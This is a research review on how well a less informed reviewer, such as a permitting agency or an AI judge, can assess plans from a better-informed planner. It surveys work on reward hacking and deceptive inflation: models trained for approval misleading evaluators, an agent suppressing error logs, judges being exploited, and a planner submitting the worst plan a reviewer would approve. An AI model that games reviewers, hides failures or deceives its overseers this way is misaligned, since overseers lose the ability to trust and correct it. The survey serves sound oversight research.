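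They also examined the 37 cases in one set of database questions where a method that repeatedly revised its answer failed but picking the best of several answers succeeded. In 29 of them, the judge had scored a wrong query above a right one. In 15 of those 29, the system had already found the correct query and then replaced it. More searching would not have fixed these mistakes.

The judge improved far more when it could see the results of running the program instead of having to predict them. On the harder set of database questions, one small model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 79.6% once it was shown whether each query worked, along with the first few rows of the result.

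*Verify2Act* (2026) comes closer to the position of a reviewer who can't run the plan first. An AI model proposed plans for a robot that moved coloured blocks, and a critic approved or rejected each plan after looking at a simulation of its result. The planner stayed the same while the world model behind the simulation changed. With the weaker world model, approval was almost no guide to whether a plan would work. Approved plans succeeded 59% of the time, while plans that went ahead unapproved, because the critic had rejected every allowed attempt, succeeded 67% of the time. With a better world model, the share of correct plans rose from 93% to 100%. The tasks were easy and the robot sometimes carried out a good plan badly, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast. Still, the result is a small-scale example of premise 4, since a reviewer with a poor enough model can't tell good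 plans from bad ones.

### Agents with a simulator to consult

Accurate predictions don't help a reviewer who doesn't know how to use them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine AI models an exact copy of their simulated environment, where they could try an action and see its effect before taking it. The experiment varied access to the copy but not the tasks.

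Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 consulted the copy in only about a fifth of the tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in nearly all of them, and its success rate dropped from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made average results even worse. Some models repeatedly tested and replanned without making progress, and others tested only the action they already favoured. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them. These results fit Wentworth's claim that much of expertise lies in knowing which questions to ask, a difficulty that neither search nor prediction accounts for.

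Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, varied the planner and the world model separately on 24 tasks that involved several online tools. Some agents made a complete plan using simulated replies from the tools, then carried it out without revising it. Others called the real tools and reacted to the replies. With a weaker planner, the best simulation raised the overall score from 36.1 to 44.8. With a stronger planner, every simulation lowered the score, from 56.6 to at most 52.1. The simulations did prevent failed and unnecessary calls, and the stronger planner scored higher with them on a revised measure that rewarded this. But when it came to completing the tasks, the stronger planner apparently lost more by giving up real replies than it gained from foresight.

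### Which part is harder for which task

Searching for a plan is harder than predicting its consequences when the rules are exact and there are many possible plans. At the mine, for example, if 20 trucks have to leave the pit one after another, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. An inspector who receives the finished timetable only has to check that no two trucks need the same loader at once, and a mediocre scheduler could do this as well as a brilliant one. Premise 3 is false for tasks of this kind, and a reviewer who can apply the rules reliably may know far less than the planner about how to find good solutions.

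For short tasks with quick feedback, whether prediction or search is harder depends on the planner and on how it measures success, as the maze and the block show. The answer also matters less to the reviewer, who can approve one stage, look at the result and then decide about the next. Software work is often like this, as long as running the software can't do serious damage.

Prediction is the harder part when a plan is long, nobody can try it first, and people understand the subject poorly. Suppose the company is choosing among four pit depths, five places for the waste rock and three treatment plant sizes. It could list all 60 designs in an afternoon, but forecasting what any one of them will do to the river over fifty years takes boreholes, chemistry and a groundwater model. Here premise 3 is true, and the agency saves very little work by receiving a finished design.

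## How accurate a reviewer's model has to be

When nobody can try a plan first, the reviewer has to make her own predictions. Premise 4 of the argument holds that these are useless unless they are as accurate as the planner's. A theorem gives this some support by showing that AI agents need an accurate model of the world to pursue a wide range of goals competently, but most reviewers have only a few concerns.

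### Judging every plan for every goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at enough different goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one.

The proof assumes a simple world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest series. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

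Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of P that satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For example, if P is 10% and the agent handles goals of depth 101 perfectly, the estimate is within 4.2 percentage points of the truth. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the estimate is within 6 points at depth 101 and within 1.9 points at depth 1,001. So an agent that can pursue long enough goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails.

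In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. In each, it will repeat the same action in the same state, say 100 times, and it must choose whether to aim for a certain result to follow at most r times or more than r times. It can't influence the result, so it can only pick the more likely option. When r is 0, "more than r" is the better choice unless the result is very rare, and when r is 100, "at most r" is certain to succeed. The agent switches somewhere in between, and if it switches at 10, P must be about 10%. If the agent sometimes chooses badly, the switching point is less clear, so the estimate of P is less precise.

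Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents they had trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A competent agent can still be ignorant of some things. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore be good at a wide range of goals and know almost nothing about rare disasters. It also doesn't have to know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, though it would need to know this to cope with a different environment. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the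 immediate result of its next action needs no model at all, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the world's state. For these agents, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about what it knows.

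Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't choose at random, choices between just two sequences of events are enough to recover the model. Suppose a mine has the same chance of breaching the sulfate limit every summer. Someone would rather bet on 21 clean summers in a row than on a breach next summer, but would rather bet on the breach than on 22 clean summers. They must think the chance of a breach is about 10% each summer.

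The extension to partly hidden worlds is weaker than it sounds. The goals are still about what really happens, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, it might not have to know the underlying world. The result may also fail if the agent has limited time, since the proof allows it to wander at random indefinitely.

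A short argument extends the theorem to reviewers, whom neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes discuss. Suppose a reviewer could correctly rank any two plans for any goal. Somebody could turn her into an agent by listing the possible plans, asking her to compare them two at a time, keeping the winner each time and carrying out the last plan left. This would be extremely slow, but in a finite world there is a finite list of plans that includes a best one for each goal, so the comparisons would eventually end. The resulting agent would be competent at every goal, so by the theorem it would contain an accurate model. The list contains no information about what the plans would cause, so the model must come from the reviewer.

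She doesn't have to be perfect either. The bound would hold with δ = 0.5 if the last plan left always had at least half the best plan's chance of success. So the global version of the argument is roughly right about a universal judge, who has to rank every plan for every goal.

Real reviewers have much narrower tasks. The environmental agency, for example, has one limit to enforce and a few designs to consider. The proof recovers each probability from choices that depend on it, so the theorem gives no reason to think a reviewer must know a probability that doesn't affect any of her decisions.

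### Models that leave out most of the world

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a wrong model is as good as the true one. Take a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that gives every state a score. For each state, a model supplies a one-step forecast:

forecast = expected reward now + γ × expected score v of the next state,

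where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same forecast in every state for every policy and function in those sets. For a reviewer, the policies are the plans she might have to judge, and the functions stand for her concerns.

Suppose the reviewer believes that the 40 mg of sulfate already in each litre of the river comes from fertiliser, when it comes from natural rock. She still correctly calculates 186 mg per litre for the company's design, and she gets the right answer for any other design that changes only how much water the mine releases or how much sulfate is in it. Her model is equivalent to the true one for judging these designs, but not for judging a proposal to clean up the river by closing farms.

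The more plans and concerns a model has to handle, the fewer inaccurate models are good enough. Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model is right for every policy and every function, which fits what Richens and colleagues later found about agents with many goals. They also calculated how quickly the range of acceptable models narrows. Describing a world with 10 states and 3 actions takes 270 independent probabilities. If a model has to be right for three sufficiently different policies and five sufficiently different functions, there are at most 150 independent ways left to change it, and with ten such functions there are none.

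A model built for a particular use can lead to better decisions than one built to be accurate in general. Grimm and colleagues compared models of the same limited size, fitting some to predict the next state as well as possible and others to get the values right. In tasks that involved moving through four rooms, playing a catching game and balancing a pole on a cart, the models fitted to values generally led to better decisions, especially when they were small. For the same reason, an agency with one modeller and sixty days should focus on modelling the river, even if it could predict the mine's ore output more accurately.

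In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relaxed the condition so that the model only has to give the right total value for each policy, under one fixed reward. Many wrong models can do this even for every possible policy. For example, a model can be completely wrong about how part of the world changes if that part never affects the reward, like the background in a video game. The best policy according to any model that gives the right value for every policy is also the best policy in reality.

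This is consistent with the theorem about general agents, because those agents have to pursue many goals, while a model of this kind only has to work for one reward. A reviewer who cares only about the river could in principle judge every possible mine with a model that leaves out nearly everything else. If the law later required her to consider noise as well, she might need a new model.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong about even one policy, because that policy may be the best one and the model may undervalue it. The mixing formula for the mine, for example, assumes that the two streams mix fully. If the company moves its outlet to a still side channel, they won't, and the formula will give the wrong answer. The reviewer couldn't tell this from her forecasts for earlier designs, even if they were all correct.

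### Margin

Decisions rarely need exact values. How much error a reviewer can tolerate depends on the plan's margin, which is the distance between its true value and the level at which her decision would change. Suppose she forecasts 180 mg of sulfate per litre for a mine, and the limit is 250. If her forecast is off by at most 50, the true figure is at most 230 and she can safely approve. If it could be off by 100, the true figure could be 280, and she can't decide without learning more. The company may be able to predict the river's sulfate level to within 5, but accuracy to within 50 is enough for this permit.

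Ranking two plans can take more accuracy, because she may be wrong about both. If her error on each plan is at most d, she might underrate the better plan by d and overrate the worse one by d. She is certain to rank them correctly only if

(better − d) > (worse + d), or better − worse > 2d.

Suppose one design would raise the river to 150 mg per litre and another to 210. The difference is 60, so a reviewer whose forecasts are each off by at most 25 will always rank the designs correctly. If her forecasts could be off by 40, she might forecast 190 for the cleaner design and 170 for the dirtier one.

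This is the worst case, but errors on similar plans often cancel. If she overestimates the sulfate already in the river, her forecasts for both designs rise by about the same amount, and she still ranks the designs correctly. She may therefore be able to tell which design is cleaner even if she can't tell whether either is legal.

The rule also covers a reviewer who picks the plan she rates highest from a long list. If her error is at most d for every plan on the list, her choice is at most 2d worse than the best plan. That condition can be hard to meet when the planner searches for plans she overrates.

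That reassurance holds only if the error is measured in units of value. A river with 260 mg of sulfate per litre has only slightly more than one with 240, but in the earlier example the mine is worth −400 in the first case and +100 in the second. The reviewer who forecast an 18% chance of a breach instead of 10% valued the mine at +10 instead of +50. The break-even value is 0, so her error of 40 was within the margin of 50.

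Premise 4 is therefore false in general. A reviewer who predicts less accurately than the planner can still tell good plans from bad ones, as long as her errors are smaller than the margins. The premise is much closer to the truth for close calls, where a correct judgment may require the planner's extra accuracy.

A reviewer has to know how wrong she might be, which is difficult. The official who hadn't heard about the sulfide-rich band of rock was wrong by 100 mg per litre, but she might honestly have reported an error of at most 20, and the permit would then have looked safe.

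### How errors in a model add up

The size of d depends on how accurate the model is and how far ahead the reviewer has to look. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has a standard result about this called the simulation lemma. It gives an upper limit on the error in a plan's estimated value when the model's prediction for each step is slightly wrong.

Suppose a mine runs for 50 years, and each year in which the river stays under the limit is worth 1. Each time the reviewer predicts how the river will change from one year to the next, she puts at most 1% of the probability in the wrong place. A mistake about the first change can affect 49 later years, a mistake about the next can affect 48, and so on. Her total error is at most

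0.01 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 12.25 good years out of 50.

For a 10-year mine, the same calculation gives 0.45 good years out of 10. A plan that lasts five times as long can have an error 27 times as large.

Many plans have no fixed end, so the usual version discounts the future instead. In one common form, it is

|true value − predicted value| ≤ q ÷ (1 − γ) + γεR ÷ (1 − γ)².

Here q is the largest error in the predicted reward for any step, ε is the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, and R is the largest possible reward. The quantity 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, errors about what happens next are more serious than errors about rewards, because their effect can grow with the square of this horizon rather than in proportion to it. This gives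 some support to Gao's view that judging outcomes is easier than predicting them. A reviewer who misjudges the harm of a polluted year adds the same error for each such year, while one who misjudges what leads to pollution can get the estimate for every later year wrong.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a tighter limit on the error, which nobody can improve on, even in its constants. This limit grows less than proportionally as the model gets worse, because once a forecast has gone wrong, the next mistake can add less error. For example, suppose there is a 1% chance each year after the first that the river goes over the limit and never recovers, and the reviewer thinks there is no chance at all. She expects 50 good years, but the true average is about 39.5. Her error of 10.5 years is not far below the 12.25 that the simpler calculation allows,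 so small mistakes in a model can still lead to large errors over a long plan.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, such as a plan to stop the pumps after three bad summers. Since better analysis can't shrink the limit much, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing the model's training objective.

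That conclusion is consistent with value equivalence. The lemma covers the worst case, in which every error shifts the value in the same direction. The reviewer who blames fertiliser for natural sulfate has a large error in her model but still judges the mine correctly. A model fitted to the decision should have more harmless errors like hers.

### Tests of coarse models

MuZero, the program that learned Go without the rules, has a model of roughly this type. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model gets values right. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. Each model's estimates of the value of its own agent's play were almost exact for very short sequences of actions, but the error grew with sequence length.

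The models were also less accurate about sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the strategies that the same agents learned later. Searching harder with a model won't help if the model's predictions don't show that a better strategy is better.

He and colleagues then let the agents search freely, instead of favouring moves they had learned to prefer. This worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than searching with the true rules. It failed completely in the other two tasks. MuZero normally avoids the problem because its learned preferences keep the search among moves whose outcomes the model predicts well.

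A reviewer's experience may work the same way. An agency that has spent thirty years approving ordinary mines may judge them very well. A planner that knows much more than the agency is more likely to propose something unusual, and the agency could then reject a good plan as easily as approve a bad one.

A model's accuracy over one step is also an unreliable guide to its usefulness over many. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a published world model, in a simulated arena where a dot has to move around two rooms with a door between them, and compared three versions of the model on the same sets of 50 trials. In the table, an error of 1 is what a model would score by predicting that nothing moves. The near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recorded path, and the far goals were 100.

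| Version | Error one step ahead | Near goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| The published version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves, no model | n/a | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate model did best by far on distant ones. With 50 steps, planning with the two more accurate models ended farther from a distant goal on average than random moves did, because the planner overshot. Singh suggests an accurate model may lead the planner to take extreme actions, but didn't test this.

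Inaccuracy itself probably didn't help. The least accurate version also used one past frame instead of three, which could explain the result, and each version was trained only once. Singh gives a good reason for caution about such comparisons. In another experiment, an early version reached same-room goals 39 percentage points more often than goals in the other room, but this difference disappeared in the corrected version. Still, anyone who chose among the three models by one-step error would have chosen badly for distant goals. An agency choosing a river model for a fifty-year permit could make the same mistake by picking the one that best predicted next week's sulfate.

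A small model can still catch mistakes by a planner with far more general knowledge. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. GPT-5.4 drafted the model's entries from online recipes, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Each action's entry lists what the action requires and what it changes. A program runs a plan through these rules and tracks conditions that a cook can't see, such as contamination spreading from raw chicken to a cutting board and then to lettuce. At the end, it checks for problems such as contaminated food left uncooked and appliances left on.

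Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote plans for 100 recipes. None produced more than 17 error-free plans, though stronger models have come out since. Many of the errors would have stopped the cook immediately, such as trying to pick up an egg with a full hand. But depending on the model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained a latent failure, which lets the cooking continue but spoils the result or makes it unsafe, and 20% to 45% contained one that no later step could undo.

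Seeing the result of each step didn't prevent latent failures. When GPT-5.4 wrote a whole plan at once, it averaged 1.75 immediate failures and 1.11 latent ones per plan. When one method gave it an update after every action, immediate failures fell to 0.06 but latent ones rose to 1.98. The updates didn't reveal the latent failures, and the extra steps GPT-5.4 took to fix other problems created more chances for them.

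Lu and colleagues got better plans from GPT-5.4 when they told it to predict each action's effects and check for hazards before choosing the action. Latent failures fell to 0.34 per plan, and the share of plans without errors rose from 13% to 54%. Telling it only to track objects left latent failures about the same, while telling it only to check for safety halved them.

The kitchen model contains nothing about how food tastes and almost nothing about the rest of the world. It works for reviewing plans because it includes the few conditions that make a meal unsafe and the program applies them at every step. An agency might do something similar with a simple account of where a mine's sulfate goes, even if the company's model is far more detailed.

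The experiment is less informative about planners that know more than the reviewer. GPT-5.4 improved greatly when reminded to look for hazards, so it evidently knew much of what it needed and failed to apply it. A simple checklist can correct that kind of lapse, but it can't reveal a danger its writers have never heard of. The kitchen rules also define what counts as a failure, so the results don't show how often the rules would miss a real hazard or reject a good meal. The experiment also didn't reward the language models for getting their plans past the checker.

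## Why plans chosen for approval expose a reviewer's errors

A reviewer usually sees a plan that somebody picked from many candidates, often because it looked likely to win approval. Even if she judges typical plans accurately, she can still be wrong about this one, because anything that makes her overrate a plan also makes it more likely to be picked.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose somebody scores several options and picks the highest-scoring one. Even if the scores are right on average, the winner's score will tend to be too high, because an option can win by being good or by being overrated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

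In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the error in each score has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The highest score averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. When the options are spaced 1 apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, a figure that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22. At a spacing of 3, the disappointment is 0.07.

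The effect is larger when the list is long. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate plans, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of them is worth 3.24 on average. The reviewer's score for each plan is its true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the top score averages 3.24 × √(1 + s²). Only a share 1 ÷ (1 + s²) of the variation in scores comes from true value, and the same share of the winner's lead is real:

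expected true value of the top-scored plan = 3.24 × √(1 + s²) ÷ (1 + s²) = 3.24 ÷ √(1 + s²).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general form of this rule, which animal breeders also use.

| Standard deviation of the error, s | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.3 | 3.38 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
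| 3 | 10.25 | 1.02 |

In the last row, the reviewer's errors are three times as large as the real differences between plans, but her choice is still worth as much as a plan that beats about 85% of the list. Independent errors therefore make review less useful but not worthless, and premise 4 is false for them.

But she can't treat the scores as the plans' true values. If the existing arrangement is worth 2, she would replace it with a plan that scores 10.25 but is worth only 1.02 on average. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each score by Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying it by 1 ÷ (1 + s²). That turns 10.25 back into 1.02. To make this adjustment, she needs a realistic idea of how large her errors are.

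Seeing only one plan doesn't protect the reviewer either. Suppose a plan is worth −100 and her errors have a standard deviation of 100. She approves it only when she overrates it by more than 100, which happens 16% of the time. When she does approve it, she overrates it by about 153 on average, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

### Rare but very large errors

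Independent normal errors are a mild case. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) describe a model that is nearly right about almost every option and completely wrong about the one that looks best. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through zero. The line is off by at most 1.5 points for 99% of doses, but it keeps rising, so the best dose appears to be 1. The predicted benefit there is 99.5, and the true benefit is 0. A second analyst who fits a straight line through zero to fresh data would make the same error.

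Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard evaluation method still produced estimated gains of about 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies. This doesn't show that the published gains are false, and one of the teams has since confirmed gains by a method that doesn't rely on a predictive model. But the weak method is common. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they found in *Management Science*, 53 used a predictive model to estimate the benefit, and 35 of those had used the same model to make the decisions.

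Large errors can even make a longer search harmful. Suppose a reviewer's errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.3, but for one plan in 1,000, good or bad, she misses something that makes her overrate it by a further 20. Her choice is worth 2.2 on average if she picks from 100 candidates, but only 1.3 if she picks from 1,000. Without the large errors, picking from 1,000 would give 3.10. The longer list is more likely to contain one of these overrated plans, which always rank first.

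In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied plans that must reach a certain score to pass, assuming that errors in the score are independent of true value. They proved that if the errors have a light tail, so that very large ones are vanishingly rare, the expected true value of the plans that pass rises without limit as the required score does, as long as there is no limit to how good a plan can be. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, the expected true value instead falls back to that of an average plan, because nearly every plan that passes has a score inflated by a huge error.

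The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Kwa and colleagues examined two AI systems that score text and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, but they warn that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

### Three planners

Whether the errors are independent depends largely on how the planner arrives at its plans.

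A planner may be indifferent to the reviewer, like a company that designs the mine it thinks best. The reviewer's errors are then unrelated to the design. An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) resembles this case. A language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics question, and a checker picked one. With a perfect checker, 77.2% of the chosen answers were right. When the researchers reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, the figure fell to 53.1%, and at 30% it fell to 28.7%. A checker that looked only at the format of the answers scored 21.3%, no better than picking at random. The case of an indifferent planner therefore supports only the graded version of the argument, unless the reviewer is checking the wrong thing or makes rare, enormous errors.

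A planner trained to win approval is more dangerous. Each time the reviewer approves a plan, training makes similar plans more likely, even if she approved it by mistake. The planner doesn't need to want to fool her, or even to represent her. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser adjusted an AI agent to please an AI judge. The agent's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any real improvement, because it had picked up phrases that the judge rewarded. Nobody had directed the optimiser to exploit this weakness. Such training strengthens premise 4, because more and more of the plans that reach the reviewer are ones she misjudges. This holds even if premise 5 is false, since a planner can exploit an error without understanding it.

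A planner that intends to mislead has to predict what its plan will cause and what the reviewer will believe. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A model may invent citations merely because answers that look well sourced earn high scores. Deception in the stronger sense requires the model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that difference. This kind of deception requires premise 5, at least for the facts it depends on. If premise 5 holds, premise 4 is close to true. Premise 2 also becomes harder to avoid, because the reviewer can't rely on the planner's forecast and has to make her own.

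Suppose that, for the list of 1,000 plans, s is 1 and the reviewer will approve any plan she scores above 0. If she picks the top-scored plan herself, it is worth 2.29 on average. With the same reviewer making the same errors, a planner that knows her scores and wants to do harm can instead submit the worst plan she would approve, which is typically worth about −1.8.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

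In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training for approval does when people see only some of an AI system's behaviour. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. People estimate the value of a course of events from what they see of it. The overestimation error is the amount by which their estimate exceeds the true value, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which their estimate falls short of the true value, or 0 if it doesn't.

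Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the best possible behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better and people overestimate it more. In overjustification, people underestimate it less, but the true value falls. For example, a student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they have worked and leave no time to plan the next week. Lang and colleagues proved that if feedback favours suboptimal behaviour over the best behaviour, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the person judging it.

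In their toy example, an AI agent installs a driver and then tries to install a second program that needs it. An evaluator reads the log. The driver alone is worth 1 and both programs are worth 11. If the second installation fails and the log shows it, the result is worth −4. The agent can also suppress the error message, and a hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is the extra harm of hiding it. The log then looks as if the agent had stopped after the driver. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability h that such a log conceals a failure, it looks to her to be worth 1 − h(5 + r). That is better than an open failure whenever

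h < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

Suppose r is 5 and the second installation works 80% of the time. An agent that reports its failures is worth 8 on average and appears to be. If the evaluator's suspicion h is 20%, an agent that hides its failures is worth 7 but appears to be worth 8.6, so training selects the one that hides them. If her suspicion were above 50%, training would select the honest one. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved wouldn't be fooled, because she would know that the agent produces this log only when it has hidden a failure.

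It may be possible to correct for what a reviewer misses. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, define a human belief model, which lists the features a reviewer cares about, how strongly each is present in some behaviour, and how strongly she believes it is present. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of the real strengths, each multiplied by the value she places on that feature. Her rating is the same sum calculated with the strengths she believes are present. Someone who knows her beliefs and her ratings can solve for her values. Lang and Forré call whatever remains undetermined the ambiguity, and they call a model with no ambiguity complete.

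In their toy example, a person rates several programs and notices no security holes, although one program has one. Her ratings would be the same whether she hated security holes or loved them, so a system that learned from the ratings could end up rewarding holes. Showing her another program, with a hole she does notice, fixes this. Suppose she gives 3 to the program whose hole she missed, because it works, and −7 to a program that seems to differ only in having a hole. A hole must then be worth −10 to her, so the true value of the program she misjudged is 3 − 10, or −7.

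This works only if somebody knows what the reviewer noticed and she can recognise the problem at least once. Lang and Forré show that a substitute for the exact belief model is enough if it can represent the same values and ratings. They suggest building one from a large AI model, but their work is theoretical.

### How training for approval misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects human evaluators. In one task, 35 evaluators read a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

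Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model using two automatic imitations of human judgment, one based on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied mainly on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted before training | After |
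|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, but its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the reward was the main cause. The models were small and the evaluators were short of time, so the figures may not apply to experts without a deadline.

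Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model. A detector built for planners that intend to mislead may therefore miss those that have only learned what wins approval.

Several later experiments replaced the human evaluators with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against judges that were mostly larger than they were. The best judge eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%, so a planner can fool a reviewer more capable than itself. How badly a judge was fooled depended on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start, and Wang found no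 sign that the gap between judge and planner mattered. But Wang tested only 12 pairings, and none had a planner much stronger than its judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a planner stronger than its judge. The planner soon learned to exploit the judge, and an even weaker judge failed sooner. This doesn't settle Wang's question, because weakening the judge also widens the gap between judge and planner. A critic trained to attack the planner's answers largely prevented this exploitation.

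Being harder to convince may not help a reviewer. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for changing a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, the number of claims it made up rose from about one per conversation to more than six. It also used false information more often with them than with neutral listeners.

Extra reviewers don't help much if they share the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was right stayed near 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning, and the effect was much smaller without this restriction. A panel of three other judges from different model families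 also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess did work, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can approve a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so it has to be good at solving the problem itself. This is close to the requirement in the plan-specific version of the argument. The method also depends on the planner being unable to predict the judge's mistakes. The official who doesn't know about the sulfide-rich rock would calculate 186 mg per litre before she opened the application. A company that knew this could submit a forecast of 186, and she would take the match as confirmation.

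## Facts the planner has and the reviewer lacks, and the reverse

A company that knows what an official has overlooked can exploit her mistake, but she may also know things the company doesn't. Premise 5 of the argument, that the planner predicts better than the reviewer, treats knowledge of the world as a single quantity, but often each side predicts some things better than the other.

Suppose the company and the official both use the mixing formula correctly. The company knows from its boreholes that the mine water will contain 1,900 mg of sulfate per litre, while the official assumes 1,500. The official grew up in the valley and knows that farmers pump 250 litres a second out of the river in a dry August. That leaves 650 litres a second in the river, while the company assumes 900.

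| Facts used | River flow (litres per second) | Sulfate in mine water (mg per litre) | Sulfate downstream (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 900 | 1,900 | 226 |
| The official's | 650 | 1,500 | 235 |
| Both | 650 | 1,900 | 288 |

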